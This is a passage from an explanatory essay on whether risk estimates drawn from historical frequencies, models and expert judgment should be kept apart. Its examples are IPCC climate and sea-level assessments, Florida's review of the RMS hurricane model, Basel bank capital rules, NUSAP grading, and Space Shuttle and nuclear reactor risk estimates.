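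They were open about this, and wrote that a solid qualitative understanding of the evidence is at least as important as the probabilities. Other researchers can also replace a single input and redo the calculation. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* used the same method and code with a revised correction for the ice age, and got a lower sensitivity. *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* describes a similar recalculation that changed only the estimate of one cloud feedback.

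So the calculation separates its evidence more thoroughly than a reactor study or a hurricane model usually does. But it separates the evidence into processes, instrument records and past climates, and each of those contains measurements, models and judgment. Sherwood and colleagues write that no estimate of climate sensitivity is purely observational, because some model must always connect what people measured to what they want to know. The table shows the result without the ice-age evidence, but nobody could add a row that leaves out judgment, since every input contains some.

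### How the IPCC reached its own range

The IPCC's sixth assessment, published in 2021, relied heavily on this work but did not copy its calculation. It gave a range for each of four lines of evidence, with emergent constraints as the fourth. The process evidence indicated that sensitivity was very likely 2.1 to 7.7°C, and emergent constraints indicated that it was very likely 1.5 to 5°C. The instrumental record mainly set a lower limit, indicating that sensitivity was very likely above 1.8°C. Evidence from past climates indicated that it was very likely above 1.5°C and extremely likely (at least 95 percent probable) below 8°C.

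They then combined the four by reasoning instead of by formula, and rounded to the nearest half degree. They set the bottom of the very likely range at 2°C, which had broad support, and the top at 5°C, the limit from emergent constraints. That limit was cautious, since none of the underlying studies had a very likely range above 5°C and several stopped near 4°C. They had added uncertainty because the method is young and many of the studies reuse the same models. They noted that combining the other lines of evidence statistically, as Sherwood and colleagues had, also gave a limit close to 5°C.

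The narrower, likely range was calculated from the best estimate of 3°C and the limits of the wider range, 2°C and 5°C. Halfway from 3°C to 5°C is 4°C, and halfway from 3°C to 2°C is 2.5°C, so the likely range became 2.5 to 4°C. Confidence was high in every value except the upper limit of 5°C, where it was medium.

Up to the third assessment, the IPCC had relied mainly on the climate models' own sensitivities. It now excluded them as a separate line of evidence, because the models already contributed to all four lines and because their results are not a sample of possible Earths. Modeling groups share code, and they may adjust or discard a model whose results look wrong. If 20 of 30 models had a sensitivity above 3°C, that count would not show that the true value has a two-thirds chance of being above 3°C.

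The sixth assessment gives separate results for each line of evidence, next to a single combined range. It does not publish frequency, model and judgment estimates separately, since each of the four lines mixes these kinds of estimate. It also has no rule that a government may act on one line and not on another.

### Two sets of sea-level projections

The same assessment handled sea level differently. According to the IPCC, by 2100 the sea will likely rise 0.63 to 1.01 meters above its 1995–2014 average under very high emissions, and 0.28 to 0.55 meters under very low emissions. The IPCC has medium confidence in these figures, which it derived from models of the climate, ice sheets and glaciers and checked against observations.

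The assessment published a second set of ranges for readers who need to know how much worse sea-level rise could get. Under very high emissions, that range runs from about 0.6 to 1.6 meters. The assessment also describes a case in which several ice-sheet processes go badly at once. Together, they could add "more than one additional meter" by 2100 (quoted in RealClimate, 2021), for a total of around two meters.

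The difference comes mostly from Antarctica and Greenland. The main projections include only ice-sheet processes that the IPCC could quantify with at least medium confidence. The second set, as the IPCC explains in its notes on methods, adds a 2019 expert elicitation by Jonathan Bamber and colleagues, in which specialists gave probabilities for future ice-sheet losses, and a 2021 modeling study of ice-cliff instability by Robert DeConto and colleagues. Ice-cliff instability is a proposed chain reaction in which floating ice shelves break up and expose cliffs too tall to bear their own weight, and each collapse exposes another cliff. Glaciologists dispute whether it would happen on a large scale.

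The IPCC combined these sources in a probability box, which keeps the lowest and highest results across methods for each percentile instead of averaging them. Suppose three methods give an 83 percent chance that sea level will not exceed 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 meters, respectively. The box's upper edge at that percentile is 1.6 meters, whereas an average would be 1.3. That edge means only that every method gives at most a 17 percent chance of a higher level.

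The IPCC says it draws this curve apart from the likely ranges because it has low confidence in projections of the processes behind it. The separation reflects a judgment about the quality of the evidence, not a division between models and expert opinion. Ice-cliff instability is in the low-confidence set even though the projections of it come from a model. The main projections also depend on judgment, since somebody had to decide which processes deserved medium confidence. But in one comparison of ice-sheet projections, the IPCC labels the expert elicitation, the ice-cliff model and the medium-confidence models separately, so readers can see which estimate came from expert judgment.

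The IPCC gave climate sensitivity a single range. It considered adding an allowance for "deep uncertainty", which covers possibilities that nobody can put reliable odds on, but decided against it because the lines of evidence were unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction and the answer did not depend on any one of them. It gave sea level two ranges because the top of the range depends heavily on whether the disputed processes are included.

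### The case against merging

Combining the sea level projections into a single distribution would require a probability that the projections including the disputed processes are right. Suppose the chance of a rise above 1.3 meters is 5 percent if the main projections are right and 40 percent if those including the disputed processes are. A coastal planner who gives the main projections an 80 percent chance of being right gets 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12 percent. A planner who gives each set a 50 percent chance gets 22.5 percent. The difference comes from their opinions about which projections to believe, but a reader who saw only the final number would not know that.

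Van de Wal (2022) objects that a complete probability distribution built on one underlying assumption, such as a single study of Antarctica, suggests more confidence than the physics warrants and could mislead the people who use it. The IPCC's presentation was partly a response to this problem. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, a review that influenced that presentation, looked at how regional assessments and policy guidance simplify the IPCC's projections. The aim was to preserve both the quantifiable and the unquantifiable uncertainty in the simplified versions.

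Some climate scientists would go further and replace probabilities with storylines, at least for outcomes of this kind. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how an outcome could happen. For example, a coastal planner might get a storyline in which warm water thins the ice shelves, they break up by 2060, and the glaciers behind them speed up. The planner can then ask whether the town would cope, and no one has to invent odds. If later evidence contradicts a step, scientists can discard the storyline. *Assembling the climate story*, a review of storyline methods, found that only three of 57 articles on physical climate storylines used them to study climate sensitivity.

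Sherwood and colleagues used storylines alongside their probabilities. They asked what would have to be true for climate sensitivity to be 1.5°C or less. Clouds would have to counteract warming strongly, which neither satellites nor detailed simulations indicate. Air pollution would have to have cooled the Earth very little, or future warming would have to be much patchier than expected. And temperatures in the ice age and the ancient warm period would have to have been closer to today's than reconstructions suggest, unless the sensitivity itself changes a great deal in warmer climates. Readers can judge this argument without accepting any particular prior.

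The objection to replacing probabilities altogether is that planners still have to decide how much to spend. A two-meter storyline would justify a very expensive sea wall if its probability were one in ten, but perhaps not if it were one in ten thousand. Mastrandrea and colleagues held that sound decisions depend on the full range of consequences and their probabilities, and they encouraged report authors to quantify the extremes where possible. If the IPCC declines to weigh the disputed processes, somebody who knows less about ice will have to do it. This is a good reason to ask specialists for their odds, but the IPCC can still report them on a separate line, as it does in the second set of sea-level projections.

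The IPCC therefore comes closer to publishing separate results for sea level than for climate sensitivity, although it divides the two headline sea level ranges by confidence, not by the source of the estimate. It also excludes the low-confidence projections from its likely range, but this rule only limits what counts toward that finding, and governments may still use the numbers. A city can properly cite the assessment whether it builds for 1.6 meters of sea level rise or for 1.01.

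## Has any authority required the three to be kept apart?

A coastal city can plan for either of the IPCC's sea-level ranges, but Florida insurers have had less choice of hurricane estimates. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted 11 insurers in the state in 1992 (Gray 2021, *Hazardous simulations*). Three years later the legislature created a commission of actuaries, scientists and officials to review the catastrophe models that insurers cite when they ask to raise home premiums. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Report of Activities* (2006) contains the standards that applied when the modeling company Risk Management Solutions (RMS) asked the commission to accept a hurricane forecast based on expert judgment.

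### What the standards allowed

Under the 2006 standards, the hurricane frequencies in a model had to reflect the record of storms since 1900 and be consistent with observations on each stretch of coast. Modelers also had to complete a form that listed the historical rates and their own rates in adjacent columns, and describe the differences. Florida's historical rates were 0.16 landfalls a year for category 3 hurricanes, 0.04 for category 4 and 0.02 for category 5. Anyone with a completed form could therefore compare a frequency estimate with a model estimate. The two did not have to match exactly. The record contains no landfall of category 3 or above in northeast Florida, so a model that copied the record would treat such a landfall as impossible.

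A separate standard covered the damage that a given wind does to a building. Modelers could use expert opinion here, such as an engineer's view that a house would lose 20 percent of its value at 130 miles an hour, but only if tests, site inspections or historical data supported it. Structural calculations needed the same support, so the commission treated calculation and opinion alike and ranked both below observation.

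No standard banned expert opinion about how often hurricanes strike. If a model included short-term changes in frequency, the modeler had to describe them.

The commission also had less power than press reports suggested. It said that its rejection of a model did not bind insurers or the state's insurance regulator, who could still accept the model when an insurer requested higher rates. Acceptance helped insurers mainly by letting them use the commission's finding as evidence, if the regulator and the state's consumer advocate could see the model's assumptions.

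### Four scientists in Bermuda

Hurricane modelers had normally used an average hurricane frequency calculated from records going back to about 1900. Boissonnade, Muir-Wood and Lonfat of RMS explain in *Atlantic Basin, US and Caribbean Landfall Activity Rates over the 2006-2010 Period* why the company wanted an alternative. About 180 hurricanes had struck the United States between 1900 and 2005, enough for a long-term average but too few to show how the risk changes over five years. Atlantic hurricane activity had increased since 1995, and scientists disagreed about whether a natural cycle or climate change was responsible. The researchers argued that since every risk assessment involves some judgment, they might as well obtain it by formal elicitation, as earthquake specialists already did.

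In October 2005, a few weeks after Hurricane Katrina, RMS met four hurricane scientists in Bermuda. According to Boissonnade and his colleagues, the four thought the high level of hurricane activity would last another 10 to 15 years. They expected landfalls to exceed the long-term average by about 20 percent for category 1 and 2 storms and 35 percent for category 3 to 5 storms.

*Florida insurers rely on dubious storm model* (St. John, 2010), a newspaper investigation, describes a less orderly process. The four scientists produced four different estimates, all above the historical average, and RMS took the mean. That raised the expected number of major hurricanes from 0.63 to 0.90 a year, a 43 percent increase, whereas the company's paper gives 35 percent. One of the scientists, Jim Elsner, later told the newspaper, "We were just winging it." He had wanted to discuss where the storms would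 go, because his research suggested that they would shift north toward the Carolinas, but the facilitator said there was no time.

Major hurricanes do most of the damage, so expected losses rose steeply. RMS put the increase at 40 percent for the Gulf Coast, Florida and the Southeast, and at 25 to 30 percent farther north, according to Claims Journal's *RMS Estimates High Level of Hurricane Activity for 2008-2012* (2007). For a house with an expected insured loss of $720 a year, a 40 percent increase would add $288. Karen Clark, who founded the rival modeling firm AIR Worldwide, wrote in Risk Management (2009) that including the larger share of major storms brought the increase closer to 50 percent in the southern regions.

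### What the commission refused

RMS submitted the five-year model, and in May 2007 the commission's inspection team told the company that the model failed a number of standards. RMS could have asked for a second inspection or taken its case to the full commission, but it withdrew the model. The commission therefore never voted on it, although newspapers and trade magazines often said the model had been rejected.

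Howard Eagelfeld, an actuary on the commission, gave the reasons to Claims Journal (2007). The team had doubts about how RMS chose its meteorologists and about some of the questions it asked them. It also objected to using years with warm seas in the calculation, and it could not verify that the elicitation was an acceptable technique. Eagelfeld added that the process did not completely rule out a five-year model, but the commission required sound science. The draft report that St. John obtained contains similar objections, including that RMS had invited so few scientists.

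RMS gave a different explanation, saying that the team could not verify that the model met the standards on using long-term landfall data, and that the standards had not been written with such models in mind. If RMS was right, even a faultless elicitation might have failed, because its result would still have differed from the historical record.

The written standards support both accounts. The requirement to be consistent with observed frequencies favors a count, but much of the inspectors' criticism was about the quality of the elicitation, which would not have mattered if no expert forecast could pass. The record also leaves the rate somewhat uncertain, because the Florida rates imply about 23 major landfalls in 106 years, and chance alone could easily move such a count by five in either direction.

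In June the company submitted a second version, which PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007) described as using a straight average of hurricanes since 1900. The commission found it acceptable under every standard, according to *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology June 21 Meeting Recap* (2007), by the law firm Colodny Fass. When the commission revised its standards that September, it rejected nearly all the changes that private modelers had proposed, according to the firm's *Florida Commission On Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Holds 2-Day Meeting* (2007). Clark wrote in 2009 that the commission had still not accepted a short-term model from anyone.

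### Two numbers for the same coast

RMS went on selling both versions. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reported that RMS advised insurers to use the five-year forecast to manage their risks and the long-term average for compliance in Florida, so the frequency used for the same coastline depended on the decision.

The forecast affected Florida's homeowners anyway. The commission's standards did not cover reinsurers, which insure insurers, and St. John found that at least half a dozen were already using the new numbers to price contracts by January 2006. A.M. Best, which rates insurers' finances, began testing them against the five-year model. State Farm added a $1.5 billion "frequency adjustment" to its potential hurricane losses, which required it to buy more reinsurance. Allstate raised the losses from its long-term model by 41 percent for the "climate cycle" and mentioned this only briefly in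 a 4,000-page request for higher rates.

A rule about one part of a model also leaves modelers free to differ on the other parts. They may agree on how many hurricanes to expect but disagree about how much damage the storms will do to roofs. In an exchange published in *RMS Response to Forecast Evaluation* (Pielke 2007), Robert Muir-Wood of RMS pointed out that his company's five-year model did not always produce higher losses than rival models that used the long-term average.

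### The hurricanes that followed

The first forecast covered 2006 to 2010. St. John reports that it implied at least 11 hurricane landfalls in the United States. Four hurricanes came ashore, none of them in Florida, and AIR Worldwide later gave the same total. Clark's long-term average of 1.7 a year gives 8.5 for the five years.

If hurricanes strike independently of one another, a long-run average of 8.5 gives four or fewer landfalls in about 7 percent of five-year periods. An average of 11 does so in about 1.5 percent. Exactly four landfalls is about four times as probable under the long-term average as under the RMS forecast. Someone who had thought the forecast twice as likely to be right should therefore have ended up thinking it about half as likely. (Hurricanes tend to cluster in active years, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker.)

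Insured losses were also low. Clark put them at $13.3 billion for the first three years, compared with $30 billion at the long-term average and $42 billion at the increased rate. *Hurricane Damage Risk and Predictions* (Pielke, 2011) quotes a later report in which Clark said that four of the five years had minimal losses. The scientists were partly right, since 19 hurricanes formed in the Atlantic in the first three years, slightly more than the average of 17.7. But fewer than usual reached land, so Elsner's unanswered question about where they would go seems to have been a good one.

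RMS's chief executive, Hemant Shah, defended the forecast in a letter that Pielke (2010) reprinted in *RMS Responds to the Sarasota Herald-Tribune*. Shah argued that a probabilistic forecast gives an average over many possible outcomes, and that any five years are a single draw from a wide distribution. He said the company had consulted 17 experts over several years, kept them away from the commercial consequences, and got remarkably consistent answers. He added that RMS had nothing to gain from overstating the risk, and that in the 1970s and 1980s the same method would have given a figure below the historical average.

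The first point is correct, and it applies to critics who treated one quiet period as a refutation. Roger Pielke, a professor of environmental science at the University of Colorado, replied that RMS had been less careful earlier, when its published account of the method called the result a prediction and did not discuss its uncertainty.

Pielke's other, more damaging reply drew on the 2008 elicitation, in which he had taken part. Seven experts each distributed 30 tiddlywinks among 39 statistical models according to how much they trusted them. The exercise reduced the expected number of major hurricanes from 0.9 to 0.8 a year. Pielke later assigned the weights with a random number generator and got nearly the same forecast. If that is right, the consistency Shah cited came from the list of models, and the judgment that mattered was RMS's in drawing up that list. RMS said the experts could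 have chosen the long-term average, but Pielke recalled being strongly encouraged not to.

By late 2010 RMS had taken the experts out of the procedure. Its medium-term forecast for 2017 to 2021 was below the long-term rate for the first time, by 1 percent for all hurricanes and 6 percent for major ones (RMS 2017). This somewhat supports Shah's claim that the approach could produce lower figures, though RMS was using a different method by then.

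### Why an average might be preferable anyway

The average since 1900 also involves judgment, because someone had to decide that storms from the 1920s belong in the same reference class as storms from the 2000s. Gray describes 2001 research that found Atlantic hurricane activity rises and falls over decades, and other work that linked warmer seas to stronger storms. If either is right, the long-term average will be too low in some periods, and a commission that insists on it will be slow to recognize a real change. Clark, one of the sharpest critics of the five-year models, agreed that insurers should include a long-term trend if anyone could measure it credibly.

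An advantage of the average is that neither an insurer nor a modeler can choose it after seeing last year's storms. Gray found that consumer groups had helped persuade regulators to accept catastrophe models after Andrew because premiums would stop jumping after each disaster. A five-year forecast made within weeks of Katrina looked to them like a broken promise. The Consumer Federation of America and the Center for Economic Justice called the forecast unscientific and urged every state to refuse it, but by May 2007 only Georgia and Florida had done so.

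Gray argues that this dispute was partly about who should pay for living on a dangerous coast, not only about whether the forecast was sound. Shah had the same concern but argued the opposite, that a low estimate would hide the danger from homeowners and give them less reason to strengthen their houses. Both arguments can be right, because the number had to serve as an estimate of risk and as a price.

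### Four ingredients for a bank

Bank regulators at first required banks to use several sources together. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for national regulators, published Basel II in 2004. One part covered operational risk, the risk of loss from events such as fraud, computer failures and clerical mistakes. Under its advanced measurement approach, a bank could use its own model to calculate how much capital it needed to survive all but the worst year in a thousand.

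The bank had to use four inputs. Two were records of losses, its own and those of other banks. The third was scenario analysis, a form of expert elicitation in which managers and specialists estimated the frequency and cost of severe events. The fourth covered the business environment and internal controls, for which a bank might consider staff turnover or the number of problems its auditors had found. Models were not a separate input because the bank used a model to combine the four.

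Many banks fitted one probability distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to their size, then simulated a very large number of years. They usually estimated the frequency and the everyday losses from their own records, and relied more on external data and scenarios for the rare, expensive ones. Some banks adjusted the final result for the state of their controls. Others treated the scenarios as a prior and updated it with loss data. The committee required banks to weight the inputs in a documented and credible way but did not set the weights.

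This left a lot to judgment. For example, a bank's specialists might consider a fraud that would cost €500 million. If they think it happens once in 500 years, an annual probability of 0.2 percent, the bank needs about €500 million to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. If they think it happens once in 2,000 years, an annual probability of 0.05 percent, the fraud, taken alone, adds nothing to the amount needed. Basel II required at least five years of internal data, or three when a bank first adopted the approach, so the bank's own data could hardly show which estimate was right.

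In March 2016 the committee proposed to withdraw the approach because, it said, complex models and widely varying practices made banks' capital figures hard to compare. The final reform, *Basel III: Finalising post-crisis reforms*, followed in December 2017.

Its replacement is a formula. A bank adds 12 percent of the first €1 billion of a measure based on its financial statements, 15 percent of the amount between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18 percent of anything above that. For a bank with €5 billion on this measure, the total is €720 million. The bank then adjusts this total by comparing it with 15 times its average annual losses over ten years. If those losses average €48 million, the two amounts are equal and the requirement stays at €720 million. If they average €96 million, the requirement rises to about €890 million.

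This calculation doesn't use scenarios, and bank managers can no longer change the result by revising an opinion. Judgment remains in the percentages and the multiplier, which the committee chose for every bank, and in decisions about which events to record as operational losses. National authorities may leave out the adjustment for past losses, and the European Union did, so the capital requirement there depends on the size of the business and not on a bank's own count of losses. To make banks easier to compare, the regulators gave up part of the frequency evidence along with managers' opinions. Supervisors may still ask for scenarios when they review a bank.

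### A grade attached to the number

The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed something milder in *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990). Their notation, NUSAP, attaches four items to a number: its unit, its spread, an assessment of its reliability, and a pedigree, which grades where the number came from. Users have to label each estimate, but they don't have to exclude any from a calculation. One of their tables for grading research looks like this.

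| Grade | Theory | Data | Acceptance by peers | Agreement among colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experimental | Total | All but cranks |
| 3 | Theoretically based model | Historical or field | High | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated | Medium | Competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guess | Low | Embryonic field |
| 0 | Definitions | Uninformed guess | None | No opinion |

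The data column ranks field records above calculations and calculations above guesses, much like the order of preference in the engineers' 1995 standard. But the theory column ranks models above statistics. The historical rate of 0.63 major hurricanes a year would get a 3 for data and perhaps only a 1 for theory. The RMS figure of 0.90 might get a 1 for data and a 2 for agreement, since hurricane scientists belonged to competing schools. The grades would show that the two numbers have different weaknesses, which a single ranking of frequency, model and judgment would hide.

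The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency included NUSAP in its guidance on uncertainty, and researchers have used NUSAP to examine energy models and emissions estimates. The best-known adaptation is in life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw material to waste. The Swiss database ecoinvent grades its data for qualities such as reliability, age and geographic fit, then widens the spread of values whose grades are poor. The final range therefore blends the grades with the measurements.

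### Separation for different purposes

Florida's commission tested a finished model when an insurer wanted to use it to justify a premium. The Basel Committee first specified four inputs, but its later formula kept only one, the bank's own losses. Funtowicz and Ravetz graded the numbers for the reader without changing the calculation. Only their scheme was mainly meant to show how far a number could be trusted. The Florida legislature also wanted reliable projections, but the questions about how RMS picked its scientists concerned bias, and the banking reform was mostly about comparability.

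Both rules restricted judgment by people with money at stake. A Florida insurer that wants to raise premiums benefits from a high estimate of risk, and a bank that wants to hold less capital benefits from a low one. Shah denied that RMS had any such interest, but its customers did, and some brokers told St. John that insurers adopted the five-year model quickly when it raised estimated losses and were slower to accept the reduction. An authority may reasonably refuse an estimate that an interested party can adjust, even if that estimate is more accurate. This argument applies equally to a model with adjustable assumptions, but much less to experts who gain nothing from the answer.

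## Does the source of an estimate show how accurate it is?

Florida's commission could reject an expert forecast without showing that it was wrong. But ranking frequency, model and judgment estimates by how much to trust them requires evidence that one kind is usually more accurate. Such evidence is scarce because the events people most need to estimate are often too rare to test the estimates. The Space Shuttle is an exception, since analysts made all three kinds of estimate for it and it flew often enough to show that some were badly wrong.

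### A thousandfold disagreement

NASA lost the Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986, on the program's 25th flight. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it near 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

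Both figures were judgment estimates. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001), in *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, report that NASA's experts put the chance of a solid rocket booster failing at 1 in 100,000 without any formal analysis of the booster. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so the figure for a whole flight could not also have been 1 in 100,000. NASA required its early risk analysts to use such opinions as data, and the analysts calculated that NASA would lose a Shuttle once in several thousand flights. This was a model estimate, but it was no more accurate than the opinions it used.

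NASA could instead have estimated the failure rate from past flights, as a safety officer cited by Feynman did. The officer found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, because the full record includes the first few flights of new designs. He wrote that with great care NASA might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. He doubled these rates for a Shuttle because it had two boosters.

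NASA knew of such records. In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones describes a study of the danger of launching a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The study found that solid rocket boosters had failed in about 1 launch in 40, but NASA substituted an "engineering judgment" of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. NASA officials argued that the old record was for rockets without crews, and that with a crew aboard "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

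They also had a model of the part that failed. On earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the boosters. Engineers fitted a formula to the damage, but some measurements were twice the predicted value and others half. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood the joint.

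| Estimate | Chance of losing a Shuttle, per flight | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 | Judgment |
| Early risk analyses | 1 in several thousand | Model with judged inputs |
| Working engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 | Judgment |
| Mature rockets, doubled for two boosters | 1 in 25 | Frequency, adjusted by judgment |
| All earlier rockets, doubled for two boosters | 1 in 12 | Frequency |
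| Risk assessment of 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 | Model |
| Retrospective calculation for the first flight | 1 in 12 | Model with hindsight |
| Actual losses | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 | Count |

### What 135 flights could settle

The second loss was Columbia in 2003, and the Shuttle had made 135 flights by the time it retired in 2011. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39 percent if the engineers had been. The worst estimate and one of the better ones were both judgments, so that label would not have helped anyone choose between them. It would have helped to ask which group worked on the hardware and which had to defend the program's budget. Feynman suspected that managers either wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding or had lost touch with their own engineers.

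The flight record can do little more than rule out the managers' figure. Two losses in 135 flights would be unsurprising if the true rate were 1 in 40, and not very surprising if it were 1 in 250. The record is even less informative about individual parts. Estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail ranged from 1 in 100,000 (management) through 1 in 10,000 (engineers at the manufacturer) and 1 in 300 (NASA's engineers) to 1 or 2 in 100 (an independent consultant). The main engines caused neither loss. But even if they had a 1 in 300 chance of destroying a Shuttle on each flight, the chance of 135 flights without such a loss would have been 64 percent. At 1 in 100, it would have been 26 percent.

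The risk also changed greatly over the program, which the average doesn't show. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model to estimate the risk at earlier points in the program. By her estimate, it barely improved over the first 25 flights, fell after each of the two accidents, and ended almost ten times lower than it began. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her figures as 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 10 soon afterward. At 1 in 10, the chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in 25 flights is 27 percent, so the actual record is consistent with her figures but doesn't confirm them.

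If Hamlin is right, the engineers were also too optimistic, by a factor of about ten. The crudest estimate, the failure rate of all earlier rockets doubled for two boosters, is the closest to hers. The match is partly luck, since her figure includes dangers other than the boosters. But Feynman had discounted the full rate because it included the early failures of new designs, and the Shuttle was a new design in 1981, so those failures arguably belonged in its reference class.

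### When models miss

Hamlin's model drew on knowledge of how both Shuttles were lost. When Benjamin and colleagues recalculated without that knowledge, the estimated risk for the first flight fell from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42. For Challenger's last flight, they found that the real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. A good model in 1986 would thus have given a far better estimate than the managers' guess, but it would still have been too low.

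The model combined general data with data from the Shuttle. Boyer (2017), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, explains that NASA started with general failure rates for valves and pumps and updated them as Shuttle data came in. For most failures with a shared cause, the Shuttle had too little history, so NASA used generic figures from a report for the nuclear regulator.

Models can also be too pessimistic. During the Apollo program, analysts calculated that the chance of a successful Moon mission was less than 5 percent, according to Jones. Apollo then lost no crew in space. Paté-Cornell and Dillon say the analysts had used cautious values for each subsystem instead of average ones, and multiplying these values together compounded the caution. With 100 subsystems that each work 99.9 percent of the time, a mission succeeds about 90 percent of the time. If an analyst cautiously enters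 97 percent for each, the result is about 5 percent. NASA's leadership responded by abandoning such calculations, which is partly why the Shuttle's managers had little besides opinion to go on.

Later assessments did better. The 1995 assessment left out some components and outside hazards but still gave a range that includes 1 in 100. Another study in the 1990s attributed about a tenth of the Shuttle's risk to the heat-resistant tiles on its underside, and identified insulation breaking off the external fuel tank as one thing that could damage them. Paté-Cornell and Dillon described this finding two years before the Columbia accident. Insulation from the tank did destroy Columbia, but it hit a different part of the heat shield, on the edge of the wing.

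Benjamin and colleagues propose using the errors of old models to correct new ones. For several rockets, they compared the early failure rate with the part of it that engineers had understood beforehand. The full rate was about ten times the understood part for the Soviet Soyuz family and three times for the American Atlas. For Delta the two were about equal, because its builders had already replaced the parts that failed on its predecessor. For a spacecraft with new technology and a tight schedule, they suggest adding four times the calculated risk to the original figure, so 1 in 500 becomes 1 in 100.

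Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can supply the probability that it is itself wrong. A count of earlier models' errors is a partial answer, since it can supply something like that probability. But the reference class is small, and somebody has to judge which old program the new one resembles.

### Reactors against the record

Nuclear engineers have a longer record than NASA, but they disagree about what to count. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors whose fuel melted significantly in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. Three of them were at Fukushima, Japan, where a tsunami struck in 2011. He compared this record with manufacturers' calculated core damage rates for reactors offered to India, which ranged from 1 to 7 in 10 million per reactor-year. At the highest of these rates, the world's reactors would be expected to have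 had about 0.01 such accidents over the same reactor-years.

After Fukushima, other researchers published counts. Apostolakis, the nuclear engineer who regarded every probability as a degree of belief, was by then an NRC commissioner, and he started a project to respond to them. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) came out of that project and collects several of the counts below. The others come from Raju and from Benjamin and colleagues.

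| What counts as an accident | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at any reactor that ever supplied a grid | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Significant melting at a commercial reactor | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, one each | 3 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
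| Core damage at boiling-water reactors with containments like Fukushima's | 3 | 1,900 | 1 in 630 |
| Core damage at US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 |

The highest rate is eight times the lowest, though all of them come from simple counts. Raju insists on counting Fukushima as three accidents because each of the three reactors also adds its years of operation to the total. This is right for calculating the average rate per reactor, but one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are closer to a single accident when judging how certain that rate is.

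Siu and colleagues object to pooling the world's reactors because doing so assumes that a Soviet reactor of the 1980s and an American one of today are interchangeable, and leaves out what operators changed after each accident. They report that even within the United States, calculated rates differ between plants by more than a factor of ten. NRC staff have refused to use the worldwide rate for individual plants. Siu and colleagues still think analysts should check their methods when counted and calculated rates differ widely.

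Whether the gap is large depends on which calculation one checks. For 61 American reactors, the calculated core-damage rates ranged from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median near 1 in 20,000. At the median rate, the chance of at least one core-damage accident in 3,840 reactor-years is 17 percent, so Three Mile Island is weak evidence that these rates are too low. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* makes a stronger case using releases of radioactivity.

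This 2012 paper uses 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year as a cautious calculated rate for large releases. At that rate, the expected number so far would be about 0.1. There have been two, counting Fukushima as one. The calculated rate gives that outcome a chance of about 1 percent, but one of the two was Chernobyl, whose design differed from the light-water reactors on which the rate is based.

The manufacturers' figures do much worse. Even counting Fukushima as one accident, Raju calculated a probability of only 4 × 10⁻²⁴ that the true rate had been as low as 1 in 10 million. He found that steady improvements in safety over the years could not account for the gap. The manufacturers could fairly reply that they were describing new designs, and that accidents at old plants are weak evidence about those, but then no record supports their figures. Raju's example shows how such figures can go wrong.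 The tsunami disabled 12 of Fukushima's 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a year, independently of the rest, exactly 12 would fail in the same year about once in 85 billion years.

A single plant's history can't show whether its estimated core-damage frequency is accurate. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) points out that a reactor still in operation has never had a core-damage accident. Researchers can get more cases by studying a wider class of accidents. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) uses 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and measures most of them by cost. Its statistical model gives a 50 percent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. But Fukushima alone accounts for almost 60 percent of the total cost of the 174, so the estimate for the largest accidents depends heavily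 on the curve the researchers fitted.

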